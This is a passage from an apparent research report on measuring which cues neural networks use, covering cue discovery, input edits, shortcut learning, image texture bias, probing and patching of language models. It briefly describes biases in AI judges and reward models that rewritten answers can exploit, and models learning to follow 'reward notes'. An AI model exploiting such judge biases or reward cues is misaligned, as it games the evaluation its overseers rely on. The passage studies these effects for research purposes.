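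The two new cues and all the previously known ones, including age, sex, race and skin tone, explained only 27% of the variance in the network's predictions. More rounds might reveal more cues, but the method would still miss some, because the generator can only vary what it has learned to draw, and people have to see and name the difference. It is therefore unsuitable for the kind of pattern that Ilyas and colleagues discovered. An analyst studying an AI model could generate pairs that differ in the model's own output, and so would not need a separate network to imitate the judge.

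### Asking a language model for cues

A language model can propose cues after reading examples of a judge's decisions. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to find the biases of AI models that choose the better of two responses. The method starts with seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A second model, the teacher, rewrites the worse response in each pair to appeal to one of these biases. The judge under study explains its choices and has to explain its reasoning further when it is wrong. The teacher then reads the explanations and proposes new biases.

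The judge's explanations serve only as a source of ideas, which is sensible because such explanations are often inaccurate. To test a proposed bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a separate test set so that they appeal to that bias. Lai and colleagues keep the bias if the judge then makes more mistakes than it did with the original answers. They kept between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven judges, including a preference for novel information. On average, the rewriting raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points.

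Any increase in errors is enough to pass this test, so a bias with no real effect could pass about half the time by chance. Lai and colleagues also used the same test cases to select the biases and to measure their average effect, so 6.9 points is probably an overestimate. A second, unused test set would solve both problems. They did check that longer or altered answers weren't responsible for the effects, but a rewrite can still change something other than the named property.

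*RewardExplainer* (2026) similarly proposes cues and tests them by changing responses. From 50 pairs of responses, it found six cues that might mislead a *reward model*, a network that scores responses during training. They included redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. With so few pairs, it could easily miss rare cues. A cue that occurs in 2% of pairs has a 36% chance of appearing in none of the 50.

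Language models also tend to propose cues that restate the judgment. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, one rival method explained 78% of the variance in restaurant ratings, compared with 76% for their own method. But one of the rival method's best cues was that the reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". An analyst of fake reviews could similarly end up with the cue "sounds insincere", which might predict a model's answers very well without identifying what in the text makes it sound insincere.

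### What R_s reveals about missing cues

If the network is deterministic, a low R_s reflects missing cues, coding errors or nonlinearity. To estimate how much is missing, an analyst can train one flexible model to predict the network's answers from the full text and another to predict them from the listed cues. If the full-text model explains 80% of the variance in held-out answers and the listed-cue model explains 50%, missing or badly measured cues account for about 30%. The remaining 20% is harder to interpret, because the full-text model may have failed to learn part of the network's rule.

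The analyst can also use the residuals to find missing cues, either by reading the reviews with the largest residuals or by running a discovery method with the residuals as the outcome. In the earlier example, where the model used only an unlisted cue that correlated at .6 with a listed one, the unlisted cue would still correlate at .80 with the residuals. If the two cues correlated at .95, the unlisted cue's correlation with the residuals would fall to .31, and a search would be more likely to miss it.

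A high R_s doesn't rule out missing cues, because the listed cues can together predict an unlisted cue well even if none of them does alone. Suppose ten listed cues are uncorrelated with one another and each correlates at .3 with the only cue that a model uses. Together they predict 90% of that cue's variance, so R_s is .95. The analyst would report a weight of .3 for each of ten cues that the model doesn't use.

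A rare cue can also decide the model's answer while hardly affecting R_s. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a phrase found in one review in 1,000 raises them by 5, the phrase accounts for about 1% of the variance. A list without it could still give an R_s of .99, even though the phrase would determine the answer for nearly every review containing it.

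## Measuring cue use by changing the input

The direct test of whether a model uses a cue is to change only that cue and run the model again. If f is the model's output, c the cue and r the rest of the input, the cue's effect on that case is

f(c present, r) − f(c absent, r)

Because the rest of the input is the same in both versions, neither unlisted cues nor correlations between cues in the original sample can bias the difference. The analyst doesn't need to know what r contains.

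This method suits networks better than people. A person who has just judged a review will recognize the edited version, so psychologists often show the two versions to different people. A network with fixed parameters can judge both in separate conversations, and comparing each review with its own edited version is much more precise than comparing different reviews. Suppose the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5 across reviews, and the effect of an edit has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the average effect is 0.05. Comparing 100 reviews that have the cue with 100 others that lack it would give a standard error of about 0.21.

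A model can use a cue that has little or no effect on average. For example, exclamation marks could have opposite effects in angry and enthusiastic reviews, and these would cancel out in the average. Researchers should also report how much the effect varies from case to case.

### Matched swaps

Deleting a phrase also shortens the text. A *matched swap* avoids this by exchanging two pieces of information within the same case. Zhang and colleagues did this in their scenarios about conflicting sources, where one source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They swapped these histories, left the current reports unchanged, and measured how many percentage points the model's choices moved toward the source that now had the better history. In separate requests, they asked the model which source had the better history.

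The table gives results for seven of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last two columns give the effects of changing whether the reports came from independent evidence and when the reported event happened.

| Model | Recognized the better source | Swapped histories | Independent evidence | Event time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 |
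| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 |

All seven models almost always recognized the better source, but the effect of swapping the histories ranged from no change to a complete reversal of their choices. Occasional failures to recognize the better source don't explain the small effects. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better source both times, the effect was still 0.7 points. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed these differences, because all seven models chose correctly at least 96.8% of the time when a trusted record settled the dispute.

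The histories may influence the model even when their measured effect on its choices is zero. For example, if another cue raises the log-odds of one answer to 4 and a poor history lowers them to 2, the model still chooses that answer. Recording the log-odds, where a developer provides them, would reveal this influence.

The effect also depends on the prompt. When the prompt restated the relevant facts, the effect of the swap in Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points across all 500 scenarios. Arranging the same facts as a ledger made little difference, but adding a rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below one point with every prompt. An auditor should therefore test a model with the prompt it will have in practice.

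### Crossing several cues

A *factorial design* combines every level of one cue with every level of the others, so three yes-or-no cues give eight versions of each case. The effect of one cue is the average output of the four versions that have it minus the average of the four that lack it. An interaction is a cue's effect when another cue is present minus its effect when that other cue is absent. For the earlier model that flags reviews with exactly one of two cues, each cue's average effect is zero, as its regression weight was, but the interaction is −2.

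Crossing cues also reveals when one cue can substitute for another, which Brunswik called vicarious functioning. Suppose a model answers "genuine" if a review mentions the street or the bathroom. If a review mentions both, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting both changes it. An analyst who edited one cue at a time would wrongly conclude that the model used neither.

Testing every combination of ten yes-or-no cues requires 1,024 versions of each case, and Laubrock's 34 text properties would require about 17 billion, even with only two levels each. Researchers therefore have to choose a few cues to cross, usually after using a regression or a search to identify which ones might matter.

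Some cues are almost impossible to separate without crossing them. Reports usually describe events in the order they happened, so an event's time and its position in the text nearly coincide in natural writing. Zhang and colleagues crossed the two. Event time moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 52.3 points and text position moved them by 43.7. For GPT-6 Sol, the effects were 99.8 and 0.2 points. In a natural sample, both models might appear to favor the latest information.

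A factorial effect is still an average over the conditions in the design. Independent evidence had an effect of only 0.7 points on GPT-6 Sol when it was crossed with history and evidence quality. The effect was 42.3 points in a different comparison, where two speakers relayed either the same record or separate ones. Neither figure measures how much weight the model gives independent evidence in general.

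### Validity and availability

With natural cases, researchers rarely know how much a model should rely on each cue. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) solved this problem in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by constructing data with only two informative properties. The *core* feature indicates the correct class more reliably, and the *shortcut* feature is easier for a network to extract.

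Each case belongs to a class y, which is 1 or −1. Within a class, the two features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of .6. Each feature has a mean of yμ, and a larger μ makes the feature more informative. A feature's *predictivity* is the probability that its sign matches the class. Predictivity is ecological validity on another scale, and values of .90 and .85 correspond to correlations of about .79 and .72 with the class.

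*Availability* is how easily a network can extract a feature. In this report, a cue was previously "available" if it was present in the case, but here availability is a matter of degree. Hermann and colleagues varied it mainly by amplifying one feature. The network receives 100 numbers,

x = α_s·w_s·z_s + α_c·w_c·z_c

where z_s and z_c are the shortcut and core features, w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and α_s and α_c set the amplification. Raising α_s makes the shortcut's contribution to the input larger but adds no information about the class.

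After training on 3,200 cases, each network classified 900 test cases that crossed 30 values of one feature with 30 values of the other, so the features no longer correlated. The network's *reliance* on the shortcut is

reliance = (2/n)·( |Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)| )

Here n is the number of test cases, and ŷ is 1 if the network predicts the positive class and 0 otherwise. Reliance is 1 for a network that follows only the shortcut, −1 for one that follows only the core feature, and 0 for one that follows both equally.

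Some reliance on the shortcut is correct, because it is informative too. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtracted the reliance of an optimal classifier, which for these data is a linear formula:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

With predictivities of .90 and .85, the optimal formula weights the core feature about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut and has a reliance of about −.67. A network that followed both features equally would have a bias of .67, although its reliance of 0 might look balanced.

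Linear networks had almost no bias toward the more available feature. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units, either ReLU or the smoother tanh, was enough to make a network over-rely on that feature, and adding layers increased the bias. When the features were equally predictive, nonlinear networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it as a shortcut even though it was less predictive.

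Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. A linear network's predictions are equally sensitive to the availability of both features, while a ReLU network's are more sensitive to that of the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ. With the predictivities above, the shortcut would need only about 1.24 times the core feature's amplification to have the larger product. But the derivation approximates the ReLU network's behavior with a simpler formula, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative. The result is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

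The same bias appeared in images. When the colors of a circle and a square indicated the class, an image network relied too much on the color of the larger shape, even when it was less predictive. In photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird or removing patches or color from the background made them rely more on the bird.

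Availability helps explain why utilization, in Brunswik's terms, can depart from validity. A low matching index, G, could mean that a network learned from a sample in which the cues had different validities, or that the more valid cue is harder to extract. More representative training cases would address the first problem, but the second might require a different architecture or form of input. Differences in availability could explain why the assistants in Laubrock's study relied on length and neglected first-person pronouns, although nobody has measured the availability of either cue to those models.

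A cue's availability explains little about why a network uses it unless availability is measured separately from use, for example by how long a network takes to learn each cue alone. In Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, networks took about 95 passes through the training data to learn a pattern of dots and 849 to learn a combination of symbols. Networks trained on images with both cues, either of which was enough to classify the image, classified 96% of images correctly from the dots alone but only 33%, the chance rate, from the symbols alone. When the dots were misleading in 23% of the training images, the networks learned to use the symbols as well.

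Availability may also depend on the training procedure. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) argues that updating a network on all the training data at once favors shortcuts, while updating it on small random batches favors core features. The proof assumes that separate parts of the network already handle the two kinds of feature, so it may not apply to networks in which the features share units.

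### Texture and shape in image networks

A *cue-conflict test* presents cues that point to different answers. The best-known example comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used software that applies the style of one image to another to make pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these images to people and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which detect patterns by applying the same small filters across an image. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN.

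The researchers then replaced the textures in the training images with the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time, so the network's design did not make the original preference for texture unavoidable.

Researchers have since found several problems with the conflict images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture often covered the background as well as the object, and that it contained color and small shapes. People also answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture consistently raised the shape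 scores of 86 networks.

The score doesn't show how often a network recognizes shapes or textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. When CNNs could choose any of their usual categories, only 4% of their answers to the conflict images matched the shape and 21% matched the texture, so a score based only on matching answers leaves out most of their answers.

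Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, and 83% when the image was cut into a three-by-three grid and shuffled, which disrupts overall shape. A six-by-six grid, which also disrupts local shapes, left only 28%. People kept 76% in that condition, and a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%. The researchers concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, not on texture.

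But shuffling small pieces might simply destroy more information than smoothing does. To compare edits that do similar damage, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, measured how far each edit reduced the separation between categories:

damage = 1 − J_edited / J_original

J is the variation between categories divided by the variation within them, calculated from a fixed set of image measurements. At similar levels of damage, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy when blurring removed texture than when a smooth distortion disrupted shape.

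Jiang and colleagues also used different edits from those in Burgert and colleagues' main experiment, and this difference, rather than matching the damage, may explain the reversed conclusion. With Jiang and colleagues' edits at their standard settings, before any matching, ResNet-50 already kept less accuracy after blurring (64%) than after distortion (72%). The result also depends on the image measurements used to calculate J. If these measurements miss information that a network relies on, two edits with equal damage scores can remove different amounts of that information.

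Kim and colleagues instead showed networks shape and texture separately. They scored each network by how highly it ranked the correct category, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. Texture accounted for .49 of ResNet-50's total score, compared with .77 on the older conflict images. However, the shape images showed objects such as clocks, while the texture images showed things such as strawberries and brain coral. The score therefore compares how well a network recognizes different categories, and no longer measures which cue it follows when shape and texture conflict.

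| Study | What the test measures | Result for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Which cue wins when they conflict | Texture, in 77.9% of matching answers |
| Burgert and colleagues | Accuracy kept without a cue | 80% without texture, 28% without local shape |
| Jiang and colleagues | Accuracy kept after similar damage | Less without texture than without shape |
| Kim and colleagues | Recognition from one cue alone | Nearly equal for texture and shape |

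These results are less contradictory than the papers' titles suggest. A network can follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and still recognize most ordinary images by shape when texture is removed. The evidence does not support a single number for how much a CNN relies on texture. A researcher studying the effects of camera blur should remove texture, while one studying misleading textures should make texture conflict with shape.

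### Comparing weights with an ideal observer

Small conflicts can also measure how a model combines two cues. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, asked six models that accept both images and text to estimate the position of a marker on a ruled line. The image showed the marker with varying amounts of blur and noise, and a sentence gave a range for its position. When the two disagreed slightly, the weight of the image was

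w = (answer − text value) / (image value − text value)

A model that copies the text has a weight of 0, and one that relies only on the image has a weight of 1. The researchers compared these weights with those of an *ideal observer*, which relies more on the more precise cue. If the errors of both cues are independent and normally distributed, its weight for the image is

w* = (1/σ_i²) / (1/σ_i² + 1/σ_t²)

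where σ_i and σ_t are the standard deviations of the errors from the image and the text. If these are .02 and .04, the image should get a weight of .8. Xie and Alanwar estimated the image's precision separately for each model, from its errors when it had only the image. An ideal observer therefore doesn't demand that a model with poor vision trust the image as much as a model with good vision should.

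All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal observer did, but their weights changed too little. The changes were between 11% and 82% as large as those of an ideal observer that treated every position in the stated range as equally likely. Between 39% and 78% of the answers exactly copied the midpoint of the range, a cruder strategy that the average weights don't show. A model with an average image weight of .3 might copy the text in most cases and read the image in the rest, without ever combining the two.

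A robot experiment in the same paper shows that redundant cues in training can lead a model to ignore one of them. The models controlling the robots received a camera image and a written instruction. When a scene allowed several tasks, so that only the instruction identified the right one, the model OpenVLA-OFT carried out a swapped instruction 97% of the time. In scenes where the arrangement of objects had always indicated the task in training, it carried out the swapped instruction at most 1% of the time and almost always completed the scene's usual task. In these same scenes, a second model, π0.5, followed the swapped instruction 28% of the time and completed neither the instructed task nor the usual one 42% of the time.

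Models don't always learn a perfectly valid cue, though. Xie and Alanwar trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT with a colored square on every image that identified the task. It followed instructions that conflicted with the square 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a version trained without squares. The base model could already process instructions, so using the squares probably helped it little during training. In Jia and Wu's experiment, by contrast, language models learned to follow reward notes although they could already answer most of the questions. The cues were perfectly valid in the training data of both experiments, so validity can't explain the difference.

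### Edits that change several things

An edit isolates a cue only if it changes nothing else that affects the model's output, which is hard to achieve in text. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models with four ways of indicating a user's race: a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation and an explicit statement. The models answered questions about health, salaries and the law for which race should have made no difference.

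The choice of cue mattered more than the group it was meant to indicate. The researchers measured how each cue changed a model's answers from question to question. These changes correlated at about .98 between Black and White users when the cue was the same, but at only about .66 between different kinds of cue for the same group. In eight of the nine combinations of topic and model, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which group received more favorable answers. In 32.4% of cases, an audit using only one cue would have differed from the majority of cues on the direction of the difference.

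Part of the reason is that the edits changed the writing as well as the apparent user. African American English lowered the text's score for reading difficulty and earlier conversations raised it, and this score predicted the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo-2 never identified users as Black from their dialect, but dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. Tonneau and colleagues infer that wording can affect answers without any measurable inference about race. They relied on the models' own statements about which race they inferred, which may not reveal every inference.

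Researchers can edit the same cue in several ways, such as through names, dialect and explicit statements. If all the edits shift the answers in the same direction, a side effect of one edit is a less likely explanation. Researchers can also compare an edit with a *sham edit*, which changes the text by a similar amount but leaves the cue alone. Sham edits can have large effects. In Zhang and colleagues' study, adding irrelevant material of a similar length reduced the effect of text position in Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 to 16.0 points. Without that comparison, the researchers would have attributed the whole reduction to the useful facts they added in other conditions.

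More realistic cues tend to change more of the prompt's other features. An explicit statement of race changes little else, but few people begin a question about overtime pay by stating their race. Dialect is realistic, but it also changes grammar, vocabulary and formality. These changes all belong in the edit if an auditor wants to know how a model treats people who write in that dialect, but they confound a test of whether the model responds to race itself.

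### Manipulation or representative sampling

Brunswik's objection to unnatural combinations of cues applies to all factorial designs. Crossing cues also makes rare combinations as common as ordinary ones, so researchers may learn how the judge handles unusual cases but little about how it normally succeeds.

Hermann and colleagues' experiment shows how large this difference can be. With predictivities of .90 and .85, the signs of the two features disagree in about 15% of the training cases but in half of the test cases. A network that followed only the shortcut would receive the highest possible reliance score, yet it would classify 85% of ordinary cases correctly, compared with about 91% for the optimal classifier. The bias therefore affects ordinary performance less than the score might suggest. Geirhos and colleagues encountered a related problem when CNNs did poorly on plain silhouettes.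 This might have been because the CNNs had never seen such images, not because they didn't use shape.

Representative sampling, which Brunswik advocated, cannot separate cues that always occur together. His preferred method, partial correlation, works only when the cues are not perfectly correlated. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues could tell which of their networks counted parentheses and which checked the nesting only by using strings that broke the usual correlation between the two cues.

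Unusual combinations may also become common later. Someone who learns that a model classifies reviews with street names as genuine can add street names to fake reviews. The old sample would then no longer represent the environment, and the model's response to the manipulated cases would matter instead. This argument is strongest when people have a reason to exploit the model, and weaker for combinations that nobody could produce, such as a 300-word review with no words on any topic.

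One part of the objection applies less to networks than to people. A person who sees hundreds of artificial cases may learn that the cues no longer correlate as usual and change strategy during the experiment. A network with fixed parameters that receives each case in a new conversation can't adapt this way, but it can still respond differently to a single case because it looks artificial.

Researchers can combine the two approaches by sampling natural cases and making small edits to the cue in each one. If the edited cases remain believable, the average effect of the edits describes the model's use of the cue in that environment. Researchers still need the unedited cases to estimate ecological validity, achievement and G, because the edits don't show whether the model's response to the cue is useful.

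Laubrock's finding about long words would be a good place to try this. A researcher could make two edited copies of the chat messages, replacing long words with shorter synonyms in one and, as a sham edit, with synonyms of the same length in the other. People who didn't know the study's purpose could reject messages that no longer sounded natural. If the shorter synonyms made Gemma 3 12B less likely to answer "AI" and the same-length synonyms did not, that would be good evidence that the model used word length or something closely tied to it, such as formality. Varying word length and formality independently could then help separate the two, although many short, formal synonyms would sound odd in a group chat.

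## Cues represented inside the network and cues that reach the output

Replacing the long words in the chat messages would show whether Gemma 3 12B uses word length, but not whether it errs in registering the cues or in interpreting them. Laubrock therefore splits the judge's side of the lens model into two lenses in series. The network first turns the cues of a text into internal states (*encoding*), then turns those states into an answer (*readout*).

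In 1995, the psychologist David Funder similarly distinguished detection of a cue from its utilization in human judges. *Accurate Personality Judgment* summarizes his theory this way. For a judgment to be accurate, relevant behavior must be available to the judge, who must detect it and then use it correctly. A psychologist who has only the judgments can't easily tell whether the judge missed a cue or detected it and ignored it.

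Neuroscientists can partly separate the information that neurons encode from the information that affects behavior. *MINT*, a toolbox for analyzing neural recordings, estimates how much of the information that neurons encode about a stimulus also informs behavior. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* measured encoding and readout separately in people, using magnetic recordings of brain activity. *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* cites work in which a decoder using neural activity told stimuli apart more accurately than the subjects did. Brain recordings are incomplete, but in a network with public weights, a researcher can record every internal state exactly, replace any of them and run the same case again.

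If both lenses were linear, a captured weight would combine the two. Let w_ji be the effect of cue i on internal state j, and a_j the weight of that state in the answer. The captured weight of the cue is then

β_i = Σ_j a_j·w_ji

A cue's total effect on the output can be zero because the network doesn't encode the cue, because the readout gives no weight to the states that encode it, or because the cue affects the output through two routes that cancel. The routes cancel, for example, if the cue raises two states by .5 each and the readout weights them .8 and −.8. Any of these reasons could explain why first-person pronouns in hotel reviews didn't affect the assistants' output.

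### Reading and changing internal states

At each layer, a language model computes an internal state for every token, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand. The state at one token can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, and the answer comes from the state at the last token. If a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, information about the text has to reach the answer through the positions that follow the text.

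A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from these states. The researcher runs the model on labeled texts, records the state h at a chosen layer and position, and fits a formula such as

ŷ = g(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and g turns the sum into a probability. High accuracy on held-out texts shows that the property is decodable. It doesn't show that the model uses it, since the states may contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a stricter test, in which researchers repeatedly train probes for a property, remove what each one finds and check whether the model's performance changes. Such tests have shown that probes don't always identify information that the model uses.

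Low probe accuracy can also be misleading. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the states at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the states at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

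*Steering* adds a vector v to the state during a run, so that h becomes h + αv, and measures how the answer changes. The vector is often the difference between the average states of two classes. A change in the answer shows that the later layers respond to that direction, but not that they rely on it in ordinary cases. A large step can produce a state that no real text would, and the vector may affect the answer by a different route from the one intended. Comparing the effect with those of many other directions guards better against the problem of unrealistic states than against that of unintended routes.

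In *activation patching*, the researcher copies internal states from one run into another. Laubrock copied them between a base model and its post-trained version while both processed the same prompt. If copying the states at the question makes the base model judge like the post-trained one, those states carry the difference at that layer, though an earlier computation at other positions may have produced it. If copying the states at the text has no effect, the result is also ambiguous, because information from the original states may already have reached later positions in lower layers.

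*Model stitching* joins the first layers of one model to the remaining layers of another. If both models come from the same pretrained weights, their layers can be joined without translation between them. Stitching can show that the weights of certain layers are enough to transfer a difference between the models. However, a stitched model can judge better or worse than both of the original models, so its behavior isn't always a mixture of theirs.

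### Authorship judgments

Laubrock compared probes with answers using *d′* ("d-prime"), the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. It is calculated as

d′ = √2·z(AUC)

where z converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. An AUC of .50 gives a d′ of 0 and an AUC of .76 gives about 1. If a model leans toward "human" equally for all texts, d′ stays the same. A negative d′ therefore can't come from such a bias. It means that the human texts tend to look more AI-like to the model than the AI texts do.

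The texts were the chat messages, the newspaper segments and 238 summaries of textbook chapters, half of them written by ChatGPT 5.3. The answer columns give the range across the six models with the same plain prompt:

| Texts | Median d′ of the probes | Answers before post-training | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −.68 to −.05 | −.81 to .28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −.36 to .60 | −1.01 to .07 |
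| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −.12 to 1.64 | −.49 to .68 |

Post-training lowered d′ by .34 on average, with a 95% interval from .11 to .56. A drop of .34 would reduce an AUC of about .60 to chance. Average d′ fell in all six model families, though only slightly in two of them, and individual results often depended on the wording of the prompt. These figures describe graded preferences rather than the models' one-word answers. In 23 of the 36 combinations of model version and text collection, the model gave the same one-word answer to more than 95% of the texts.

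The probes learned from labels that the models never received, and a classifier based on word frequencies did at least as well on the chat messages (d′ of 1.73), so the probes' accuracy does not show that the models knew who wrote the texts. Probes trained on the newspaper segments also ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. The models' internal states contained cues from which a probe trained on labeled texts could recover authorship within each collection, but apparently no general signal for "an AI wrote this" that the models could have used in their answers. The gap between probes and answers was similar for the hotel reviews, with a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0 for the probes and 0 to .86 for the answers.

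With 16 labeled examples in the prompt, d′ rose reliably in most of the tested conditions, which suggests that part of the problem was a correctable mistake about which properties indicate AI writing. But the post-trained models still did worse than their base versions in all five comparisons.

Post-training also changed how the models used the stated proportion of AI-written texts, a cue whose proper effect is easier to calculate. When the prompt gives this proportion as 80% instead of 20%, an ideal observer's log-odds rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, the log-odds of five of the six models rose too much, by 3.67 to 10.93, partly because their log-odds had become more extreme in general.

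### Negated statements

For another judgment, post-training had the opposite effect. The models had to say whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated the true from the false statements perfectly in all six base models, which with 748 pairs gives the maximum d′ of 4.54. The answers were much less uniform:

| Model | Answers before post-training | Answers after |
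|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | .80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The base versions of Gemma 3 rarely produced either answer word, so their first values are less certain. Apertus and OLMo 2 improved during supervised fine-tuning.

Laubrock trained a second kind of probe on statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In the base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2, it ranked false negated statements above true ones, which suggests that it detected only whether the city was in the country. In the fine-tuned versions, it ranked them correctly. Two probes of the same states can therefore give opposite impressions of what a model represents, depending on the statements used to train them.

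### Where post-training made the difference

Laubrock patched and stitched versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 from before and after supervised fine-tuning to locate the changes. For the textbook summaries, copying the states of the text at layer 16 of 32 changed nothing in either model. Copying the states at the question and the answer cue transferred the whole difference. The Apertus base model fell from .43 to −.42 when given the fine-tuned model's states, and the fine-tuned model rose from −.04 to .41 when given the base model's.

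Results from the lower layers make it less clear that only the readout changed. In Apertus, the text states carried between about a fifth and two thirds of the difference at several layers up to layer 12, but in OLMo 2 they carried none at any layer. Stitching also suggested that early layers were involved. When the first eight layers of fine-tuned Apertus fed the base model's upper layers, d′ fell to −.50, well below its value in either parent model. The same combination had little effect on the chat messages.

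For the negated statements, the positions after the statement accounted for all of the improvement from about the middle of the network onward in all four models tested. In earlier layers, the statement's own states mattered too. In OLMo 2, moving these states from the fine-tuned model to the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. Every later layer belonged to the base model, so it could process a negated statement correctly once the statement was encoded differently. In the other three models, this share peaked between 19% and 45%. Post-training can therefore change either lens, and a better answer alone isn't enough to tell which one changed.

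The steering evidence is weak. Laubrock steered the last position along the direction from human to AI texts in 17 combinations of model, layer and text collection. In six of them, this moved the answer more than steering along the control directions did, always toward "human". None of the six results would remain significant after correcting for 17 tests. They also reveal little that the answers don't already show. If the answer depends roughly linearly on the state at the last position, moving that state from the average human text to the average AI text has to reproduce the difference already visible in the answers. Across all the judgments tested, the steering effect and this difference correlated at .91.

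### Changing the readout by training

Patching locates a difference between two models but can't show which training data caused it. Laubrock therefore fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 added judgments of German news texts. The added judgments had correct labels, random labels or labels that called the more formal texts AI-written. A further version asked about the topic of the texts instead. The table gives the resulting d′ for authorship, averaged over three training runs:

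| Added judgments | New texts from the training source | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −.30 | −.06 | −.12 | .04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −.58 |
| Formality labels | .11 | −.35 | .32 | −.29 |
| Random labels | .13 | −.06 | .03 | −.21 |
| Topic question | .04 | −.19 | −.03 | .04 |

Training with correct labels greatly improved judgments of the newspaper and textbook texts, which came from different AI models than the training texts did, but it reversed judgments of the chat messages. Probes could still detect the authorship of the chats about as well as before (1.32 after training, compared with 1.42 before), so the training hadn't erased that information.

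If the model had learned to report whatever distinguishes AI-written news, a probe trained to detect such news should predict its answers to individual chats. Laubrock fitted such a probe in the base model before fine-tuning. Its scores for the 300 chats had a rank correlation of .68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only .04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Word-based classifiers trained on the same news predicted the answers less well, and controlling for their scores hardly weakened the relation between the probe's scores and the answers. This is good evidence that fine-tuning linked the answers to features the base model already had.

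It doesn't explain the original decline, because the 20,000 ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce the effect of OLMo 2's official fine-tuning. A search of the official data found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false and none to judge authorship. That fits the idea that post-training improves a judgment when the data contain valid examples of it, but the search could have missed requests with unusual wording.

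### Are concepts linear inside a network?

Linear regression on cues can fail because a network's rule is nonlinear. The last step inside a standard language model, however, is linear. Let h be the final state and u₁ and u₂ the lists of numbers that the output layer assigns to two answer words. The log-odds of the answers are

ln(P₁/P₂) = h·(u₁ − u₂)

This is a weighted sum with known weights and no residual, but its inputs are thousands of unnamed numbers, and all the nonlinear processing happens before the sum. A linear analysis is useful at this stage only if concepts that people can name correspond to directions in h.

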